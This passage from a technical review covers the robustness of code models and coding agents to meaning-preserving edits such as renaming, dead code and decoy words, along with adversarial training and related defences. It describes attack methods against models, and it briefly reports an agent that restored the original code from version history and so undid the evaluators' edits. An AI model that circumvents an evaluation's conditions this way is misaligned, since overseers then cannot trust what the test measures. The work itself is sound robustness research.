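Some of these drops may come from faulty edits. Five people compared original prompts with their edited versions, and most of the raters judged the meaning exactly the same in about 90% of the pairs. But a model can also fail after an edit that makes the prompt clearer. In one original description, the function must determine whether all the numbers "are different from each other are not". Translating the description into another language and back changed the wording to "to see if all numbers differ from each other". InCoder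 solved the task with the garbled wording, but with the clearer wording it wrote a function that gives the opposite answer.

### Separating the effect of an edit from chance

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model solves a problem in 80% of runs and an edit doesn't change this rate, the model will still fail in about 20% of runs after the edit.

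| Test of the harmless edit | Apparent result |
|---|---|
| One run before the edit and one after | 20% of the right answers flip |
| Five edited versions, one run each | RP@1 is 0.8⁵ = 33%, so RD@1 is 59% |
| A search that tries up to 20 versions and stops at the first failure | The "attack" succeeds 99% of the time |

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Most services let users approximate greedy decoding by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to 0. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, don't allow this setting. Greedy decoding also tests only one of the answers a user might receive.

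Comparing RP@1 with ordinary Pass@1, as RD@1 does, is misleading for a model that samples its answers, because five runs have more chances to fail than one. The evaluator can instead run the original prompt as many times as the edited ones and calculate the same measure. In the example, there is a 33% chance that all five runs on the original prompt succeed, the same as for one run on each of the five edited versions, which shows that the edit had no effect.

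If a model answers each prompt correctly 80% of the time and the evaluator runs each prompt once before and once after a harmless edit, right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right flips are equally common, at 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases each. A clear excess of right-to-wrong flips suggests that the edit does harm.

With a limited number of runs, the evaluator must decide whether to test many edited versions once or a few versions repeatedly. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, work out the answer for estimating an average success rate. Let p be the chance of success on one edited version, σ² the variance of p between versions, and ν the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance from chance within a version. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated success rate is

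(Kσ² + ν) / R.

This is smallest for K = 1. If σ² = 0.02, ν = 0.14 and R = 20, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points with 20 versions run once each, and 11.0 points with four versions run five times each. A new version adds information about both sources of variation, while repeating an old one only reduces the noise for that version. The evaluator still needs repeats to show that a particular version causes failures.

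### Type inference and code translation

*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) introduced TF-Bench, which tests how much language models depend on names. It contains 188 tasks from the standard library of Haskell, a language with strict types. The model receives a function's code and the types of everything the code calls, and must infer the function's type. For example, a function that counts the characters in a text has the type `String -> Int`. A compiler checks whether the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, so the benchmark doesn't need a test suite.

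A second version of the benchmark replaces every name with a letter and a number. For example, `Int` might become `T1` and a function might become `f1`. The robustness score is the accuracy after renaming divided by the accuracy before it, times 100. This is similar to 1 − RD@1, except that each task has only one edited version, so there is no worst case to take. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the two highest scores, but newer models have since superseded both.

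| Model | Accuracy before renaming | Accuracy after renaming | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.91% | 52.66% | 64.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.42% | 55.85% | 61.77 |
| o3-mini | 90.43% | 48.40% | 53.52 |
| GPT-4o | 84.57% | 38.12% | 45.08 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate than o3 both before and after renaming. Its score is lower only because its accuracy was higher to begin with. After renaming, the two models differed by only about six of the 188 tasks.

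He and colleagues also tried each kind of renaming separately on three older models. Renaming types reduced performance the most, followed by renaming functions. Renaming type variables had much less effect, as one would expect, because Haskell programmers normally call them `a`, `b` and so on.

Reasoning before answering helped most on the renamed tasks. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 30.3% to 51.1% on those tasks and from 78.2% to 83.5% on the original ones. The model could evidently work out many of these types, but often didn't when it had to answer immediately.

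*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a December 2025 survey of security in AI for code, reports a less favourable result for reasoning from an experiment on translating code between languages. The survey tested Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3 on 200 examples from each of two earlier benchmarks.

The first benchmark, CoTR, covers translation between Java and Python. It edits programs without changing their behaviour, for example by exchanging loops or rewriting conditions, and uses tests to check the translations. The six language models had smaller relative drops in performance than older transformers such as CodeT5 and PLBART, but the figures for the older models came from the original papers rather than a new run on the same 200 examples. The models with built-in reasoning had larger relative drops than the others.

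Qwen3 had one of the largest drops when translating Python into Java. Its Pass@1 was 55.8% and its RD@1 was 38.3%, which implies an RP@1 of about 34%. *SoK* traces the weakness to output that didn't fit the format the tests required, such as answers with missing static methods. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped. The drop had little to do with understanding the code, but an evaluator who only counted failures would have attributed it to difficulty with edited code.

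On the second benchmark, CodeRobustness, the reasoning models were among the most robust. This is weaker evidence of robustness to behaviour-preserving edits than the CoTR results, because one of the benchmark's attacks deletes part of the program's syntax tree, which can change what the program does. The benchmark also scores translations with BLEU, which measures how closely their wording matches a reference. A correct translation loses points for using different variable names, while a wrong one can score well if its text is nearly the same as the reference.

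### Coding agents on edited repositories

An agent that fixes a bug may read dozens of files before it changes one. In an August 2026 study, Mahmud and colleagues tested how edits to those files affect the agent's success. They used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the original SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software projects. In each task, the agent receives a repository and a description of a problem, and must produce a patch that makes certain failing tests pass without breaking any that already pass.

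They ran Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Mini-SWE-agent is simple, while OpenCode has more tools and can hand work to sub-agents. They tested each model and scaffold pair on two benchmarks, which makes 16 configurations.

Each agent attempted every task 20 times on the unmodified repository and once on each of 20 edited versions. Each edited version received three transformations, chosen at random from a set of 14, and these typically affected about 7% of its lines. The edits always included the files that the correct patch changes, wherever the transformations could apply. Two of the transformations put a word from the problem description in dead code, so that an agent searching for the word finds lines unrelated to the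 bug.

To check the transformations, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one throughout three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before. They didn't repeat the check on every edited repository, so a rare faulty edit could account for some failures.

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in six of them the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero. The largest average fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. These falls can't be compared with CodeGen's 71.1%, because they are averages over the edited versions. A worst-case measure would be hard to interpret here, since even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would complete 20 runs without a failure only 36% of the time.

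The models' robustness ranking depended on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the most robust of the four models in one scaffold and the least robust in the other.

| Fall on SWE-bench Verified, in points | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Average of all four models | 1.3 | 1.9 |

With 28 tasks and success rates of 80% to 90%, each model's figure has a standard error of up to about two points. MiniMax's change of 2.2 points could therefore be noise, but Qwen's change of 5.3 points is less likely to be. Either way, someone who picks a model for its robustness should test it in the scaffold they will use.

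The study gives little evidence about which tasks are fragile. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7-point fall, but with 20 runs on each side of the comparison, a change on a single task has to be roughly 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. The 95% interval excluded zero in only 14 of the 432 combinations of task, model and scaffold, which is no more than would be expected by chance.

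Mahmud and colleagues also found that the edits made successful runs on SWE-bench Verified more expensive in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. An agent can read more files and run more commands when the code is confusing, so part of the damage is higher cost rather than failure.

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 of the runs in detail. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the problem description, and the decoys misled it. In another, Kimi attributed a failing test to a string that a transformation had split in two, and submitted a wrong patch without trying to fix the failure.

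Agents, unlike classifiers, can also undo the edits. MiniMax found the transformations in a project's version history and restored the original code before writing its patch. Such a run measures performance on the unmodified repository. Reversals were frequent when a transformed version contained many decoys, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. An evaluator should search the logs for reversals and report how many occurred.

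As of early October 2026, there appear to be no published results on how behaviour-preserving edits affect the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests both models, along with 15 other agent systems, but it changes the task or its surroundings while the agent is working, so the agent has to respond to the change rather than ignore it. It saves the agent's state midway and continues from there both with and without the change, which removes differences that arose earlier in the run. The same method would be useful for testing behaviour-preserving edits.

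High success rates make such a study harder. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that frontier systems now solve almost every task in the repaired benchmark. If an agent nearly always succeeds, small losses of robustness may show up only on the hardest tasks or in the resources it uses.

### Whether a drop shows memorised benchmarks

Many benchmark tasks come from public code that was online long before the models were trained. A model's training data may have included the bug, the fix and the tests, and the model may reproduce the fix when the surrounding names match. Renaming would then lower its score by making the task unfamiliar, even if renaming does not hurt its performance on code it has never seen.

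The two explanations have different consequences. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the edited ones. If it solved the other 12% only by remembering their fixes, then 68% is the better estimate of how it performs on new code, and editing new code would not lower its score further. If its understanding is fragile, similar edits to new code would also lower its score by about 12 points. RD@1 is 15% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

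Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, looked for direct evidence of recall. They tested GPT-5.1 and three smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Experts revealed the description of each SWE-bench Verified task piece by piece, without giving the model access to the repository, and checked whether the model produced details it hadn't yet been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks. Naming an affected file is the weakest evidence, because a model might guess it from general knowledge of a well-known project. But on more than 18% of the tasks, each model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which are much harder to guess.

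Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories in four ways.

1. A language model rewrote the problem description.
2. A translation layer gave files, classes and functions new names. `QuerySet`, for example, became `LedgerSuite`. The layer translated the agent's commands back, so the original code still ran underneath.
3. A tool changed the order of functions and classes within files.
4. An agent rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it.

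The four changes together lowered Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the individual changes, the new names lowered it the most. To find out why, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to tasks created after the models' release.

| | Pass@1 on old tasks | Pass@1 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the model remembers fixes | Falls | Stays the same |
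| Expected if its understanding is fragile | Falls | Falls |
| Result | Fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points | Stayed about the same |

This is good evidence that memory accounts for much of the fall on the old tasks. The evidence would be weaker if the new tasks were much harder, because the score of an agent that solves few tasks can't fall much. The disguises also made the agents work harder on the new tasks, so familiar names and layouts seem to help an agent navigate a project even when it can't remember the fix.

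Memorisation may also help explain why Mahmud and colleagues found smaller drops on the same benchmark. They renamed only local variables and left the problem description unchanged, so an agent could still recognise the project and the bug. However, the two studies used different models, and an agent that relies on class and function names would show the same pattern without having memorised any fixes.

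TF-Bench can't show whether a model infers a function's type from the code or recalls it from training. Its functions are older than any language model, and a model that has memorized Haskell's library can give the type of `map` without reading the code. He et al. acknowledge that the functions may be in the training data. Testing the models on functions written after their training would provide a comparison.

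Memorised answers can't explain all the results on smaller models. The LSTM in the CARROT study was trained only on OJ's training programs, yet renaming made most of its correct answers on unseen programs wrong. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues inserted print statements, text chosen to mislead the model hurt its performance more than random text did, although the rest of the program was equally familiar.

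An evaluator without newer tasks can look for other signs:

- **Recall:** Ask the model for the fix without showing it the repository, then compare the tasks it recalls with those it doesn't. A fall only among the recalled tasks points to memory.
- **Original names:** Check whether the agent uses names that the edited repository no longer contains. An agent that writes `QuerySet` when it has only seen `LedgerSuite` is probably remembering the project.
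- **Choice of new names:** Compare sensible new names with misleading ones. Both hide the original, so a larger fall with misleading names suggests that the model relies on what names mean.

Comparing the agent's patch with the official one is a weaker test of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found too little overlap for the patches to be word-for-word copies, but notes that this doesn't rule out memorisation. A model could remember where the bug is and how to fix it, then write the fix with different code.

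A project's popularity is also a poor guide to whether a model has memorised it. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, used GitHub stars as a rough measure of exposure. But all the projects in SWE-bench Verified are popular, so even the least popular ones may be in the training data. The paper concludes that the decisive control is a benchmark newer than the model's training data.

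## Retraining on adversarial programs

When attacks flip most of a model's answers, developers usually respond with adversarial training. They take programs that fooled the model, attach the correct labels, and train the model on them. On OJ, the edited programs keep the labels of the originals, so developers don't have to label them again. But finding the programs takes a lot of computation, because different edits fool the model each time its weights change.

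### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that make the average loss on the n training programs as small as possible:

min over w of (1/n) Σ L(w, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Adversarial training replaces each program with the worst version that the allowed edits can produce:

min over w of (1/n) Σ [max over x′ in T^k(xᵢ) of L(w, x′, yᵢ)].

The developer solves the outer minimization by choosing the model's weights, and the attacker then solves the inner maximization by choosing the most damaging edits for those weights. Programs that fooled an earlier version of the model are therefore solutions to the inner problem only for that version's weights.

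Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for programs of realistic length, and the developer would have to repeat the calculation after every update of the weights. In practice, developers run an attack and train on whatever it finds. If A(w, x) is the program that the attack returns for x, the objective becomes

min over w of (1/n) Σ L(w, A(w, xᵢ), yᵢ).

The attack can only return a program in T^k(x), so the loss on that program is at most the maximum loss over T^k(x). The developer wants to reduce that maximum, but training reduces a lower bound on it, so the maximum itself may not fall.

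Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 after one rename and 0.05 after another. The loss, −log p, is 0.92 for the first rename and 3.00 for the second. If the attack finds only the first, and training raises the probability there to 0.9, the training loss falls to 0.11, but the worst loss, on the second rename, may still be 3.00. A low training loss, like a high estimated robustness R̃, can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Certified training avoids this ambiguity, but only where its bounds are tight enough to be useful.

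Data augmentation is similar to adversarial training but takes less compute. The developer edits the training programs at random, without consulting the model, which replaces the inner maximum with an average. This works well when harmful edits are common, but when they are rare, random edits mostly miss them, just as a random attack does, so the training data includes few of the cases the model most needs to learn.

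### CARROT's training loop

The CARROT study, which measured very low robustness on OJ, used the same attacks to make the models more robust. Its training loop has five steps.

1. Draw a sample of programs from the training set.
2. Attack the current model on each of them.
3. Add the resulting programs to the training data, with the labels of the originals.
4. Train the model on the enlarged set.
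5. After a while, return to step 1 and replace the old adversarial examples with new ones.

On OJ, the study used 2,000 to 4,000 adversarial examples at a time, beside 41,581 ordinary training programs. They made up between 4.6% and 8.8% of the data. If every program counts equally, the objective with 4,000 examples is roughly

0.91 × (average loss on ordinary programs) + 0.09 × (average loss on adversarial programs).

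This mixture differs greatly from the min-max objective, which puts all the weight on the worst-case versions of programs. It helps the model stay accurate on ordinary programs, but it also limits how strongly training counters the attack.

Retraining uses a small number of adversarial examples mainly because generating them takes a long time. At 10.4 seconds per program, attacking all 41,581 training programs once would take about 120 hours. Attacking 2,000 takes just under six hours, and attacking 4,000 takes 11.6 hours. Ten rounds with 4,000 new examples each therefore take about as long as one round with the whole training set. The attacks are independent of each other, so developers can split them across several machines.

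Adversarial examples become less useful for training as the model learns them. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct label's score (the number that the network turns into a probability) is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that label. As the model learns an example and p rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the gradient shrinks 90-fold, from −0.9 to −0.01. Renewing the examples too early wastes time on attacks, while waiting too long wastes training time on examples the model has already learned. A developer can check how many of the current examples still fool the model and attack again once most of them no longer do.

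If the developer chooses program pairs to attack at random, the sample will be about as imbalanced as the data. Only about one pair in 15 in OJClone is a clone, so 2,000 random pairs would include about 133 clones. Nearly all the adversarial examples would be labeled "not a clone", and training on them could make the model less likely to report clones. If the main worry is a student who disguises copied homework, the developer should attack more clone pairs than a random sample would contain.

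The attack used to generate training programs has to remain effective as the model improves. Random renaming flipped few of the LSTM's correct answers even before retraining, so it would supply few useful examples afterwards. CARROT's gradient-guided renaming is a better source. The developer also has to choose whether to train on one kind of edit or several.

### Gains in estimated robustness

The CARROT study retrained an LSTM and ASTNN, which encodes a syntax tree for each statement, on adversarial programs for both OJ and OJClone. R̃ rose in all four cases when the training included both renaming and dead-code insertion.

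| Task and model | R̃ before | R̃ after | Gain in points | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OJ, LSTM | 1.4% | 19.4% | 18.0 | 13.9 |
| OJ, ASTNN | 0.8% | 4.2% | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| OJClone, LSTM | 47.6% | 55.9% | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| OJClone, ASTNN | 84.7% | 90.1% | 5.4 | 1.1 |

The study's main result is that robustness became 5.3 times as high on average. That number is the mean of the last column, and the OJ LSTM accounts for about two thirds of that column's sum. The mean of the other three values is 2.5, and on OJClone neither model's R̃ rose by as much as a fifth.

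Averaging ratios also favors models that start with low robustness. ASTNN's robustness on OJClone began at 84.7%, so its ratio could not exceed 1.18. One alternative is to measure the share of failures that training removed. For ASTNN on OJClone, the share of inputs that failed fell from 15.3% to 9.9%, a reduction of 35%. For the LSTM on OJ, it fell from 98.6% to 80.6%, a reduction of 18%. By this measure, ASTNN on OJClone improved the most, despite having the smallest ratio, and ASTNN on OJ improved the least, with a reduction of 3%.

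The gains on OJ are too large to be sampling error. In a sample of 2,079 programs, the size the study used for its attacks, retraining would raise the number of programs still classified correctly under attack from about 30 to about 400 for the LSTM, and from about 17 to about 87 for ASTNN. But neither retrained model would suit a developer who needs a classifier that withstands attack. The LSTM still failed on about four fifths of programs and ASTNN on 96%, either because the attack succeeded or because the model was wrong even without it.

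On OJClone, the starting values are higher but harder to trust. Even the hardened ASTNN scores below a model that always answers "not a clone", and its true robustness may be far lower than 90%. An evaluator would need R̃ for each class to tell whether ASTNN became better at recognising disguised clones or just reported fewer clones.

Training on both renaming and dead code was best in only one of the four cases. This is unexpected, because R̃ counts a program as flipped if either attack works, which should favor training on both. If the number of adversarial examples is fixed, adding a second kind leaves fewer of the first, and the loss may outweigh the benefit when one kind causes most of the flips. Random variation between training runs may also determine which mixture comes out best when the differences are small. Developers should compare several mixtures on validation data, including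 training on a single attack.

### Edits missing from the training data

Training a model to resist one kind of edit may do little to protect it against another. The CARROT study tested the OJ LSTM with dead-code insertion after three kinds of training.

| Training | Accuracy under dead-code insertion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1% |
| With renaming | 24.3% |
| With dead code | 53.8% |

Training on renaming raised accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 33.7 points for training on dead code. This may be because the inner maximum in the renaming objective covers only renamed programs, so programs with an extra branch don't contribute to the loss. A model can lower that loss by relying less on names and more on the order of the remaining tokens, which a dead branch disturbs.

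The result is also a reason to name the edits used in training when calling a model "adversarially trained". An evaluator who tested the second model only with renaming would see the improvement it was trained for and miss that dead code still reduces its accuracy to about a quarter.

Developers don't necessarily have to train on every possible edit. Renaming and dead-code insertion are very different, but a model that has learned to ignore `if (0)` branches may also cope with `while (0)`. How well training on one kind of edit protects against another has to be measured for each model and each pair of edits, so evaluators reserve some kinds of edit for testing.

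### Effects on ordinary programs

Adversarial training can make a model worse on programs that nobody has attacked. After training on renaming, ASTNN's F1 on unmodified OJClone pairs fell from 94.6% to 89.3%. This is a larger loss than it may seem. From the formula for F1, the number of errors for each clone found is

(FP + FN) / TP = 2(1/F1 − 1).

After retraining on adversarial programs, ASTNN made about 24 errors for every 100 clones it found, up from about 11. Accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, because most of the data are non-clones.

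Retraining on adversarial programs could worsen a model's performance on ordinary programs, because a model that learns to ignore names loses useful clues. But adversarial examples also add variety to the training data, which can help a model generalise. In their 2020 study of MHM, Zhang and colleagues reported that training on its examples improved both robustness and ordinary performance. The effect on ordinary performance therefore has to be measured in each case.

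Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Let a be the share of inputs that come from an attacker, c the fall in clean accuracy, and g the rise in accuracy under attack. Hardening increases the number of correct answers overall if

a > c / (c + g).

If retraining lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18 points, it improves overall accuracy when more than 10% of inputs are adversarial. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. For a malware scanner, one missed attack can do far more harm than one false alarm, so retraining may be worthwhile even when attacks are rare. A code search tool that nobody attacks could lose more accuracy than it gains.

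### Sequences of edits and pre-trained models

Three experiments from 2020 to 2022 varied the attack, the model and the training method. They used networks much smaller than the language models of 2026, so their numbers are mainly useful for comparing methods.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained models against sequences of program edits. Their attack suits training because part of it doesn't depend on the model's weights. A developer can apply each sequence to each program once, leaving blanks for the names and strings, and store the results. As the weights change, the developer only has to use the gradient to choose new names and strings for the blanks.

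The number of sequences is still a problem, since there are 32,768 possible sequences of five edits. Suppose the developer tries ten random sequences for each program. The chance that at least one is among the most damaging tenth is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, but the chance that they include the single worst sequence is only 0.03%. Training would then mostly use damaging sequences, but rarely the worst ones.

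Training on edits chosen to harm the model beat training on random edits in every comparison that Ramakrishnan and colleagues made. They also found that code2seq, which reads paths through the syntax tree, was harder to make robust than their simpler seq2seq model. A more elaborate representation of the code therefore didn't make adversarial training easier. Similarly, ASTNN gained less from it than the LSTM did on OJ.

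For pre-trained transformers, developers add the adversarial examples during fine-tuning, which takes much less computation than repeating the pre-training. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also receives information about how values pass between variables, on examples from ALERT, their attack that uses natural-looking names. Accuracy on ALERT's adversarial examples rose by 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT.

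These gains are not directly comparable to CARROT's best gain of 18 points, which looks several times smaller, because the two tests measure different things. If the increases are in percentage points, the models' accuracy must have started below 12.5% and 8%. That fits programs selected because they had fooled the original models, on which accuracy starts at or near zero. R̃ also counts the programs on which a model fails after a new search.

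A hardened model's accuracy on old adversarial examples can be much higher than its accuracy under a new attack. Suppose ALERT flips 536 of 1,000 correct answers, which matches its success rate against CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction. If the hardened model is right on 88% of those 536 examples, 64 still fool it. An attacker who searches again may also find new variable names that fool it on many of the other 472 programs and the 464 that survived the first attack, and the accuracy on old examples puts no upper limit on how many.

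The averages also combine tasks on which the original models differed greatly in how vulnerable they were. Before hardening, ALERT's success rate against GraphCodeBERT was 76.95% on one task and 7.96% on another. A gain of about 90 points on the successful examples would affect roughly seven programs in ten on the first task, but only about one in fourteen on the second.

### Hardening vulnerability detectors

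Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, ZigZag, on four detectors of vulnerabilities in C code. Their attacks used eight transformations from Tigress, a tool that rewrites C programs. They applied each transformation to every program, without searching for the version that harmed detection most.

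A correct label is harder to guarantee here than on OJ, because the vulnerability has to survive the rewriting. If a transformation removed the flaw but the program kept the label "vulnerable", retraining on it would teach the detector to raise false alarms. Li and colleagues had experts check 200 rewritten programs by hand, which took about 105 hours, or half an hour per program. The experts confirmed that the vulnerabilities were still there.

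SySeVR, which examines slices (small groups of related statements), failed most severely of the detectors. It missed 9.9% of the vulnerable examples on unmodified programs, but 68.1% on a test set that combined the originals with their eight rewritten versions. The defence's developers then rewrote the training programs with three of the eight transformations and retrained SySeVR in two ways.

| Training of SySeVR | Safe examples flagged | Vulnerable examples missed | F1 | Training time |
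|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9% | 68.1% | 35.7% | 2.5 hours |
| Adversarial | about 16% | about 32% | about 70% | 4.7 hours |
| ZigZag | 8.4% | 19.2% | 81.7% | 11.5 hours |

The values for ordinary adversarial training follow from the differences that Li and colleagues report. It produced about three quarters of ZigZag's gain in F1 in less than half the training time, though they call its effectiveness far from satisfactory. The three models take about the same time to classify a program, so ZigZag needs extra time only during training, which would be easy to justify for a detector that people use for years.

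Li and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training leaves many examples close to the decision boundary, which separates "vulnerable" from "safe" in the network's feature space, so another small edit can push them across. Their method, ZigZag, uses two classifiers that share one feature generator, the part of the network that turns code into numbers.

1. Train the feature generator and both classifiers on the original programs. The classifiers start from different weights.
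2. Keep the features fixed and find the rewritten programs that at least one classifier gets wrong. Train the classifiers to disagree as much as possible on these programs, while remaining right on the originals.
3. Keep the classifiers fixed and train the feature generator so that they agree on the rewritten programs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For SySeVR, the researchers used eight rounds.

If c₁ and c₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities that a program is vulnerable, step 2 increases the average of |c₁ − c₂| on the difficult programs, and step 3 reduces it on all the rewritten ones. Step 2 matters most when both classifiers make the same mistake, because they already agree and step 3 alone would not correct the mistake. Making them disagree shows that the program's features are unreliable.

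Two classifiers can agree on the wrong label, so the method relies on their accuracy on the original programs to move predictions for the rewritten versions towards the correct label. The results suggest that this mostly works, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having two classifiers and how much from the alternating training.

On unmodified programs, ZigZag raised F1 by 3.9 points for SySeVR and 1.0 for a convolutional detector, but lowered it by 2.7 and 1.4 points for two detectors built on bidirectional LSTMs. SySeVR's F1 improved because it raised fewer false alarms, though it missed slightly more vulnerabilities than before (10.9% instead of 9.9%).

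Training on some transformations protected against others much more than it did in the CARROT study. SySeVR with ZigZag averaged an F1 of 82.5% on the three transformations used in training and 79.5% on the other five. Training on all eight instead of a smaller set improved F1 by only 0.7 points on average.

One reason may be that the eight transformations share side effects. In an example from the paper, Tigress splits a function in two, but it also turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop, replaces arrays with pointers and replaces named constants with their values. If Tigress makes changes like these no matter which transformation the user selects, a model trained on three transformations has already seen part of what the other five do. An evaluator could test this by running programs through Tigress with as little transformation as possible, or by using a different tool for the held-out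 edits.

The test also measures average performance over fixed edits, which is an easier standard than accuracy under attack. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on the harder standard from 19 real vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, Wireshark and OpenSSL that the original SySeVR missed after the code was rewritten. With ZigZag, the detector caught each of the 19 in at least one rewritten form, but an attacker could still hide 12 of them by choosing the right transformation.

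### Fine-tuning large code models

For a language model that writes code, attaching the correct answer takes more care than for a classifier. If an edit changes a name in the prompt, the reference solution must use the new name too. Otherwise the developer trains the model to ignore the user's names. Many different programs may also be correct, so a high loss on the reference solution doesn't prove that the model would have written an incorrect program.

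The attacks also take a lot of computation. At CARROT's average of 174 calls per program, producing 2,000 adversarial examples takes 348,000 calls. If the model needs five seconds to write each solution, one copy would take about 20 days. A developer with access to the weights can save time by using the loss on the reference solution to choose edits, which takes a single pass through the network. The model then only has to generate code for the most promising candidates, and only that code has to be tested.

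Fine-tuning on ready-made edits avoids the search. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tried this on six code models in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*. They edited only the English descriptions of programming tasks, not the code, so their results give little direct evidence about renaming or dead code. The edits ranged from typos and synonyms to translating a sentence into another language and back. For example, replacing "return the sorted list" with "give back the list in order" is a harmless change.

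For each of the six models, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one version on unedited data and 32 on edited data, for a total of 198. The version fine-tuned on unedited data is a useful control because it separates the effect of the edits from the effect of additional training, which a simple before-and-after comparison cannot do.

Fine-tuning on edited data usually reduced the relative drop (the share of solved problems that a model no longer solves after an edit) by around 4% to 6%. Models that were initially weak improved most. Pass@1 was usually around 1% to 3% lower than after fine-tuning on unedited data, though it was sometimes higher.

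Those two effects partly cancel. If the relative drop is defined as in ReCode, the robust pass rate RP@1 equals Pass@1 × (1 − RD@1). As an example, we can use a hypothetical model that solves 50% of the problems and has a relative drop of 40%, treating the reported changes as percentage points.

| | Pass@1 | RD@1 | RP@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 40% | 30.0% |
| Typical result | 48% | 35% | 31.2% |
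| Less favourable result | 47% | 36% | 30.1% |

In the less favourable case, the relative drop improves by 4 points, but the retrained model solves about the same share of edited problems as it did before retraining, and fewer unedited ones. A smaller relative drop can therefore overstate the benefit to users. The differences of 1 to 3 percentage points are also small, amounting to about two to five of the 161 HumanEval problems in the study. Liu and colleagues ran many significance tests without correcting for their number, so the general pattern deserves more confidence than the result for any single combination of model and edit.

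Because the edits came from fixed datasets, this retraining is closer to data augmentation than to min-max training. The researchers note that they didn't explore adversarial training schedules. A model that has learned to cope with common typing errors may still fail when someone searches for the most damaging error.

Parameter-efficient tuning can reduce the resources needed for the training itself. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction has 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8% as many.

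Training a small correction instead of the whole model takes less memory, but the attack still has to run the whole model, so searching for adversarial examples soon takes up most of the computation. A small correction may also have too little capacity to undo a model's widespread reliance on names. Developers can check by hardening the same model both ways, using the same adversarial examples, and then running a new attack on each version. They can also store the correction separately from the model. A company could then turn it on for code from strangers and leave it off for its own programmers, who would keep the original model's accuracy on clean code.

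Code search needs yet another form of adversarial training, because the attacker's aim is to make a particular snippet rank highly. An appendix to *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), a study of attacks that transfer from one search model to another, tries out such a defence. It pairs each query with its correct snippet and uses a snippet modified to attract that query as a "hard negative", an incorrect answer that the model is likely to mistake for a correct one. With similarity scores s⁺ for the correct snippet and s⁻ for the modified one, and no other candidates, the usual loss is

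−log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻))].

If the modified snippet scores 3 and the correct one scores 2, the correct snippet's share is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss by moving the correct snippet closer to the query and the modified one further away.

*Vulnerable Code Search* evaluates this defence with queries that don't overlap with the training data, so the model can't succeed by memorising snippets. The attacks are static. One set comes from the unhardened CodeT5+, and the other transfers from a different model, OASIS. This reasonably simulates an attacker who prepares snippets on a public model and can't query the hardened one, but an attacker who can query it would search for new snippets that fool it.

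## Normalising code, changing what the model learns, and rejecting suspect inputs

Adversarial training has to search for new harmful edits whenever the model changes. Developers can avoid that search by rewriting every program into a standard form before the model receives it. They can also train the model to treat equivalent programs alike, or check incoming programs and reject or repair suspicious ones.

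### Rewriting programs into a standard form

A normaliser N turns a program x into a standard version, N(x). The developer trains the classifier f on normalised programs and normalises every new input, so the system's answer is f(N(x)). If an attacker changes x into x′ and N(x′) = N(x), the classifier receives the same text and gives the same answer.

For renaming, the normaliser can replace names with numbered placeholders in the order in which they first appear. The prime-number function then becomes:

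```c
int f1(int v1) {
    int v2, v3 = v1 > 1;
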